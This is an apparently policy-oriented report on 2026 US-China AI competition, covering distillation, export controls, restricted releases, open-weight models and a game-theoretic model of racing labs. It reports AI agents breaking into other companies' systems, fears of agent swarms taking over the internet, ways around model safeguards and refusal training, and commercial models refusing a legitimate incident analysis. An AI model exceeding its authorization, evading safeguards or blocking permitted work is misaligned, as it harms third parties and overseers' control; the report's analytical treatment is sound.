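Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and they exclude the experiments behind the training runs. American companies also get very different results from their chips. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the estimated compute. But errors of a few tens of percent can't explain the mismatch between China's compute and its lag. Chinese companies made up for much of the missing hardware in other ways, possibly through better methods of their own, methods that others had published, or the outputs of American models.

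### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. In the textbook version, they have the teacher itself, so the student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A developer that only buys access to a rival's model usually sees just the finished text, which carries less information. That developer can also use the rival's model to grade the student's answers and train the student on those grades.

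AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show how this works. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller models on them.

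Training on an American model's answers appeals to a developer short of chips because one expensive answer can be used many times, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. The American company has already paid for the computing needed to find out how to solve the problem. The developer pays for the answer and then for the much cheaper work of training on it.

But the follower still needs a capable student model, which takes a lot of chips to train and run. Distillation also passes on only the skills that the follower's questions bring out, so it works poorly when the teacher's reasoning is hidden or the teacher refuses to answer, and it does not work on a model that its developer keeps private. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

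Hacking may be a skill that transfers badly through distillation. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks that involved writing attacks on a browser component. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder sees this as support for the view that Moonshot had distilled an American model. That explanation is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a distiller would collect few good examples. But a model from a laboratory with fewer chips or less interest in hacking could have the same weakness, so the result is weak evidence about how Moonshot trained its model.

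### The dispute over how much China copied

Three US security agencies made the strongest accusation in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe this distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

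Billions of tokens would be a tiny fraction of the trillions used to pretrain a large model, but a lot for the later stages of training, for which the Shanghai team judged about ten thousand examples worth using. This volume is therefore consistent with Chinese developers building their own base models and relying on American models to teach them particular skills, such as step-by-step reasoning.

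At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reported. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points to prominent American developers that have also built products on top of Chinese open models. Those developers use weights that the Chinese companies chose to publish, so their example doesn't answer the complaint about broken terms, but it does show that China's developers produce work worth borrowing.

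An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and people close to Chinese companies would like the credit.

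Attempts to quantify the dispute are very rough. Gan's range of 58% to 94% for the share that diffusion supplies rests on forecasters' judgments and does not separate distillation from published research and stolen secrets. The blogger scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration, and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, but doubts this is a good estimate. Followers may improve faster because the leader has shown which directions work, or because they train for the skills a popular index measures.

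### What happens when supplies shrink

The recent tightening, which has begun to cut off both chips and model outputs, may provide better evidence. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the source is right about the safeguards, the delay suggests that distillation was more than a minor convenience for Z.ai.

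Z.ai also provides some evidence for the other side. That same month it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai, which sells the model, says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is right, Z.ai's own design greatly reduced the hardware it needed.

Moonshot depends more directly on foreign chips. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents the computing power it trains on and gives priority to overseas providers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times.

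If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast. A developer five months behind today would be about 11 months behind a year from now if the Americans kept up their pace. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lower figure of up to nine months. Moonshot's expectation is a forecast from unnamed sources, and a company with fewer chips might release less often but improve more each time. The forecast is still the most direct statement from inside a Chinese developer of how much chips matter to it.

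The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time. If Chinese AI development slows in 2027, researchers will have trouble telling whether the cause is a shortage of chips, a shortage of answers from American models, or both.

### From a restricted follower to a paused leader

Export controls restrict the follower, unlike a pause, which restricts the leader. American companies have kept producing better models under the controls, so China's developers have always had something new to copy. This can hide much of the damage a chip shortage does to their own research.

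The earlier example of the copying follower, which is six points behind and gets 80% of its progress from the leader, shows how. If a chip shortage halves the follower's own research from 0.2 points a month to 0.1, the gap widens at first. But a wider gap leaves more to copy, so the follower soon matches the leader's speed again, slightly further behind. In the last row of the table, the shortage also halves the rate at which the follower can copy, since training on a rival's outputs takes chips too.

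| Effect of the chip shortage | Gap while the leader keeps going (points) | Time to catch up once the leader stops (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.0 | 12 |
| Halves the follower's own research | 6.8 | 17 |
| Halves its own research and its copying | 13.5 | 35 |

In the middle row, the controls add less than a point to the gap while the leader keeps going. Once the leader stops, they add five months to the time the follower needs to catch up, because the follower has less and less left to copy and must cover more of the distance with its own research. If the follower copied nothing, halving its research would halve its speed at once, and after three years it would be 24 points behind instead of six.

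China's lag has instead stayed within a range of months for more than three years, despite a large and lasting deficit in computing power. China may have learned a great deal from the United States, or its own algorithms may have improved fast enough to make up for the missing chips. The trouble at Z.ai supports the first explanation and GLM-5.4 supports the second, and both are probably true to some extent.

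An American pause would show how much of China's progress depends on American outputs. If its developers rely on them heavily, their past speed overstates how fast they would close the gap, and they would slow down as they approached the American frontier. If most of the progress is their own, they would continue at nearly the same pace. In either case, chips would matter more than they have so far, so the United States would have a stronger reason to keep its export controls during a pause than it has now. Dropping the controls as a gesture of good faith would speed up the part of China's research that an American pause doesn't affect.

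The pausing companies would also have to decide who could use their existing models. A rule that made them devote their chips to serving outside customers would give distillers more answers at lower prices. A follower could use those answers to get most of the way to the paused model's level, but it would need to do its own research, and have the chips for it, to surpass that model.

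## Held-back American models and Chinese open releases in 2026

In 2026 American companies and the US government began to restrict who could use the strongest American models, while Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. Most of the American restrictions limited the release of models, and only one stopped any training. Events from April to August are therefore better evidence of where customers go when the best models are expensive or hard to get than of what a pause would do.

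### April to August

On April 7, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Its Project Glasswing program gives vetted organizations early access to its cybersecurity models to find and fix flaws, according to The Next Web.

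On June 12 the government imposed a much harsher restriction, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic promised to restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

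On June 25, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The government had never asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 government-approved organizations, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes. The limits ended on July 8. A White House official denied that the government had given permission, saying such decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

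These delays split President Trump's allies in the technology industry. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that restricting access to the best American models undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the delays "hugely bearish", since investors may pay less for a company if the government can hold up its best product. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted clear regulation instead of a "moving target".

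On July 16 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests on the Arena website. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in general text while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on July 27 and has since done so. In its technical report, Moonshot rated the model slightly behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

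Alibaba (2026) announced the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and published its weights about ten days later, the first time it had done so for a model from its top tier. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the open version handles only text, while the original also handles images.

Between these releases, OpenAI halted some of its training after a security incident in July. The halt lasted two weeks and was less complete than Sam Altman had made it sound, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In mid-August OpenAI was still doing smaller training runs, other research and product work. It held back its largest reinforcement learning runs for longer. In these runs, a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. OpenAI restarted a large one on August 28.

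On August 7 OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. It had rated the risk "Critical", a level at which its own policy committed it to pausing development. Anthropic had made a similar commitment but withdrew it in February, reasoning that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

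### Little change in frontier capability

The release restrictions did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from training new models, so they gave Chinese developers little chance to catch up. The June order may have slowed some of Anthropic's research for 19 days because it barred foreign employees from using the two models.

If OpenAI's halt had stopped all its work from mid-July until August 28, an equally fast follower would have gained about six weeks on OpenAI, but nothing on Anthropic or Google. The actual loss was smaller because much of the work continued. OpenAI's new safeguards also add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Even if they added 20% to all training, the result would be a one-time delay of about six weeks, assuming computing grows at its usual rate of fivefold a year.

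Neither the June restrictions nor OpenAI's halt can explain how good Kimi K3 is. Moonshot launched it 34 days after the order against Anthropic, and in the same week that the victim of OpenAI's runaway agents disclosed the break-in. Training and testing a model of that size almost certainly takes longer than 34 days.

Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by about five months on Epoch AI's index, a lag at least as long as the average for open models in May.

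The evidence on hacking is less consistent. In June, Axios reported on two security evaluations that found Chinese systems level with the best American models. A month later, UK AISI and CAISI found the American models well ahead. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes had disabled the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Part of the disagreement may therefore be over whether to measure a model's full capability or what customers can get from its public version.

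Withholding a model may even have slowed followers by keeping its answers from companies that would use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, Moonshot had a harder time learning from Mythos Preview than from a model on general sale.

### A larger change in access

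Fable 5 was unavailable to customers worldwide for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 was available to only about 20 organizations for 12 days. Those organizations had an advantage over competitors who had to wait, and the government gained influence over both models' developers without passing a law.

Foreign customers learned that an order from Washington could, with almost no notice, take away a model they relied on. A company running an open model on its own machines did not face that risk. But most of Anthropic's customers had an easier alternative than switching to an open model, because the order left all of Anthropic's other models on sale.

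Safeguards can block access too. In July, AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran the analysis on its own hardware with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work took hours instead of days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company.

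GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier in hacking ability but still good enough for what Hugging Face needed. However, Hugging Face turned to it because of safeguards on models already on sale, and those safeguards would be just as much of an obstacle without a pause. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". American companies could probably fix the problem by giving verified defenders versions with looser safeguards.

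### Who gained users

By mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. This ranking is the best sign that open models gained users, but it probably overstates how many they gained.

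The ranking counts tokens, and cheap models produce far more tokens for the same money. At the prices CEPA reports for DeepSeek's V4 Flash and its expensive rival, a company that spent $1 on DeepSeek and $99 on the rival would get 47% of its output from DeepSeek.

Many customers also buy American models directly, so their use never appears on OpenRouter. One small example is *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology research, which accessed eleven American models through their makers' own services and used OpenRouter only for the two Chinese models.

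Even so, open models have become useful for paid work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. The remaining 5% could still be worth a lot, because companies would keep the expensive models for their hardest problems.

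Chinese models gained users in the same weeks that the government restricted American ones, but the timing alone doesn't show that the restrictions caused the shift. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes Chinese open models as already in wide use around the world by December 2025, months before the restrictions. Price is an obvious alternative explanation. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that open-weight use had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". On hacking tasks that both models always solved in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. CEPA also describes a price war in July.

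The restrictions mostly affected the newest and strongest models, but much of the growth in Chinese models came from routine work that didn't need them. Separating the effect of the restrictions from other causes would require daily usage figures, ideally for Fable 5's own customers, rather than a weekly ranking of the most-used models. If those customers moved to Chinese models faster than other companies did after June 12, and some came back after July 1, the restrictions probably played a part. The reliability of running models on their own hardware may also have persuaded some businesses, but price explains more of what customers and executives described.

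### Why open weights are hard to pause

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide because every copy ran on machines it could control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and pass it on. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, concedes that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Alibaba, for example, could not recall its Qwen models. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8, Qwen Large Language Model Surpasses 3 Billion Global Downloads* (2026) reports that people have downloaded them more than 3 billion times and made more than 300,000 new models from them.

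Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to add skills or remove safeguards. This is cheap because the original developer has already paid for the most expensive part, and such a run could easily stay below any limit meant for frontier training. UK AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In its own tests, AISI did not need to do this when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, because trying again a few times was enough.

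A pause in training would not remove the dangerous abilities that models already have. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Later open models may also need less computing power than a pause prohibits. Moonshot achieved about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency with Kimi K3 than with its predecessor, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. If that means the same ability from 40% of the computing, and the gain repeats, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train would need 4 × 10^25 one generation later and 1.6 × 10^25 after two. A rule banning training runs above 10^26 operations would have to tighten repeatedly to keep models of the same ability out of reach. Moonshot's figure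 may not apply to smaller runs, though, since some of the best-known improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale.

Open models that take little compute to run have already come close to some closed models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model from November that has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. The model scored higher than one version of GPT-5.6 on a test of using software tools but was well behind on expert science, so efficient design has not replaced scale for every task.

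An open model doesn't depend on a single host. When *BixBench3* tested GLM-5.2, Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius, Together and Chutes all supplied answers. A government could order hosts in its own country to stop, but customers could switch to hosts abroad or run the model themselves. The largest models are harder to move to new hardware. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, which is far too much for a home computer but manageable for a company with a small cluster of AI chips.

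### What open developers still need

People can copy and adapt existing models throughout a pause, but a much stronger model still requires a large training run, which takes money and chips. Very few developers of open models can train anything the size of Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, and a government could find those companies as easily as it could find OpenAI. Whether a pause covers them depends on whether their government takes part.

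Chips are a serious limit for Chinese developers. Moonshot, for example, expects the new export rule to slow its releases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further, arguing that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. That claim is probably too strong for the long term, given how much Chinese developers have improved their methods, but it fits their record so far.

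Open developers would also have no new closed models to distill during a pause. Open releases depend, too, on developers' willingness to publish. Stanford HAI says the long-term business case for open models is uncertain and the Chinese government is not guaranteed to keep supporting them. Alibaba has already left the image features of its best model out of the open version. If a pause left a Chinese company with the strongest model, the company would have more reason to charge for it, and Beijing to keep it secret.

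How far open models could advance before reaching a paused American frontier depends partly on where they start. These are the main recent estimates:

| Published | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General (Epoch AI) | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
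| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The latest general estimate predates Kimi K3, and the gap it describes is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two hacking estimates use different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't necessarily mean open models fell further behind.

UK AISI treats open models' lag behind closed ones in hacking as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before open models can exploit them. If frontier closed developers paused, defenders would have the usual few months, or somewhat longer, before open models matched the last closed ones. After that, new dangers would arrive only as fast as open developers could produce them without newer closed models to follow.

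### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 and reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models set off a public argument about openness. Microsoft organized an open letter, which appeared on July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signers in early August, and CEPA later put the number at over 270. The signers include Nvidia, Google, Meta and Amazon.

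The letter argues that open models lower costs, let customers control their own data and keep the benefits of AI from ending up "in a few hands". It acknowledges that open weights carry risks, but warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and defends distillation as a normal technique, but accepts that governments should act against unlawful copying.

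OpenAI signed the letter late. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models. Many other signers have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run open models, and cloud companies rent out the machines they run on.

Anthropic was the most prominent company that refused to sign, and it has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. In Anthropic's July 27 reply, Amodei denied ever asking for a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who would ignore the ban.

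Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That fear doesn't depend on whether models are open, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only China's army and security services can use. Both sides worry about concentrated power, but the letter focuses on a few companies and Amodei mostly on states.

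Amodei's second concern is misuse, on which he directly disagrees with the letter. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help defenders of computer systems, who can close a hole within hours of finding it, but it is very little evidence about biology, where defenses take much longer.

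Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that the systems that stop one cyberattack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target, but many hospitals are not well defended.

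Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree to them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalizing open models would favor closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models.

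The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly excludes open ones, according to The Next Web. A pause with the same scope would restrain companies that can still withdraw their models after release, but not those that release open models, which can't be withdrawn.

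## The slowdown proposed by the leading companies

In the second half of 2026, the leading American companies themselves began to ask for a slowdown. The main documents are an employees' statement from July, an essay that Dario Amodei published on September 12, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29. None of them requires any company to develop AI more slowly.

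### What the companies have promised

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", avoided that disagreement by asking only for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Endorsing it required little of them, because nobody would have to use the tools yet.

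By September some of the companies' leaders thought it was time to slow down. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems in July. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

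Amodei thought that the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
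2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". His company, SpaceXAI, competes with Anthropic but also rents it a lot of data center capacity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*.

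Evaluators inside AI companies can warn and publish, but they can't slow a company down by themselves. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Still, if companies did agree on a speed limit, they would need someone to check that their rivals were obeying it, and evaluators with an employee's access could do that.

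Seventeen days after the essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up internal controls to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

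In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a federal law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI without people holding it back. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps toward following the other principles. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In this report's terms, the companies have proposed pacing and rejected a pause.

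### A model of competing companies

Axios reported in July that the companies say none of them can risk slowing down alone. Gan (2026) turned this explanation into a mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

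At full speed, each company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Capability research has diminishing returns, so a company needs four times the computing power to progress twice as fast. Research also becomes easier as models improve and help with it, so by the end of the period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

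Safety knowledge builds up separately. With 5% of computing power, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. The hazard, meaning the rate at which catastrophe threatens in a given month, is

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where *F* is the model's capability and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h* covers the danger from models already in use, and *k* × speed covers the danger from training stronger ones. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which makes the probability 75%.

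A company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it spends longer exposed to the danger of the models it already has. In Gan's main scenario, the added knowledge outweighs the added danger. Halving the company's research share from 50% to 25% delays its finish by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because its computing power keeps doubling every six months.

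Three identical companies compete in this setting. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and a company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

Suppose three companies are moving at full speed and one considers waiting an extra month. Its delay would raise everyone's chance of survival by about 2.8%, from 25% to 25.7%. It would also reduce the company's expected payoff by about 2.8%, nearly all because the company would be less likely to win the prize. The two effects cancel out, so the company has no reason to wait. If all three waited together, their odds of winning wouldn't change. The chance of survival would rise by about 8.3%, to just over 27%, and each company would lose only 0.25% of its expected payoff, because it would be paid a month later.

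The companies therefore race even though all of them would be better off going slower. Each one weighs the danger to itself and ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals. Even when the companies coordinate, they ignore the harm to people outside the industry, because Gan's common rule is the best one for the three companies together.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
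| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company holds back to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 20 at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

(The 20 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule in the last row is close to a pause. Companies would use almost 95% of their computing power to serve customers and almost none to improve capability. They would finish only because their computing power keeps growing. After 69 months, 0.06% of a company's chips would provide more than three times the research computing power that a racing company starts with. The 12-month version is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and in the model it leaves the danger at almost 50%.

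A company that held back alone would reduce the risk about a quarter as much as the same limit would if it applied to all three companies. It would also finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in 80. A voluntary pledge by all three would be unstable because each could gain by secretly speeding up.

In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still chooses how much research it does. Its audits could push companies to do more safety research, but the companies would use part of the extra safety to go faster. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Combining the same safety requirement with a common limit on research would lower it to 4.1%.

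Gan leaves out the other ways audits might help. For example, an auditor might find a dangerous flaw that leads a company to shelve an AI model. Gan's model therefore supports a narrower criticism, that the Accord leaves the reward for speed unchanged.

### How much rests on assumptions

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgment. Gan assumed the value of the prize, how fast computing power grows and what share of it racing companies spend on research. He then set the advantage of a head start at the level that would make companies choose that share. The model therefore can't test whether commercial rivalry causes the race, but it can show how strong the rivalry would have to be to make companies accept so much danger.

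The benefit depends heavily on the starting risk. If racing has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so coordination removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, Gan cannot reproduce the assumed research share, because a month of delay is worth so little that the companies would go even faster.

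For anyone considering a slowdown, the most important assumption is how productive safety research will be. In the main scenario, it produces knowledge at a constant rate for 69 months. Over the 51 months that the common rule adds, it makes a model of any given ability about 80 times less dangerous. Nora Belrose objected to the 2023 pause because she thought safety research would stall without stronger models to study. If it stalled completely, delay would only add months of exposure, and in Gan's model the companies would not slow down even under a common rule. A moderate shortfall would do much less damage. If safety research were three-quarters as productive, the common rule would still lower the probability to 7.4%.

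Amodei would presumably reply to Belrose that current models already offer plenty to study, since he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is plausible for the first year or two, because the July incident alone raised many questions that researchers could investigate on existing systems. Nobody knows whether it would remain true for nearly six years.

### Why publication could slow the race

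Gan also finds that the race disappears if every company publishes all its capability findings at once. Each discovery then reaches rivals immediately, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Research by any one company advances the frontier they all share, which brings forward its own payoff and the shared danger in the same proportion. Each company therefore has the same reasons to be careful as the three companies have jointly, and it does as much research as the common rule would allow.

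This is a weaker argument for open-weight models than it sounds, because real releases work very differently. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after launching the model, but had worked on it in private for much longer. In Gan's model, a company that finished six months ahead of a rival would have about 1.6 times the rival's odds of winning, so private research restores much of the reason to race. Published weights also don't reveal everything about how a model was trained, though a good technical report can explain much of the rest.

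The result also requires every company to publish. At present the followers publish and the leaders mostly don't, so the leaders can learn from open models while keeping their own discoveries secret. If the American companies shared everything, foreign rivals would read it too, which would help the followers that American governments most want to keep behind. Gan leaves this out of the model, but it is a serious problem for the policy. Publishing only within the United States would require controlling who could read the findings, and thousands of people would need to see them.

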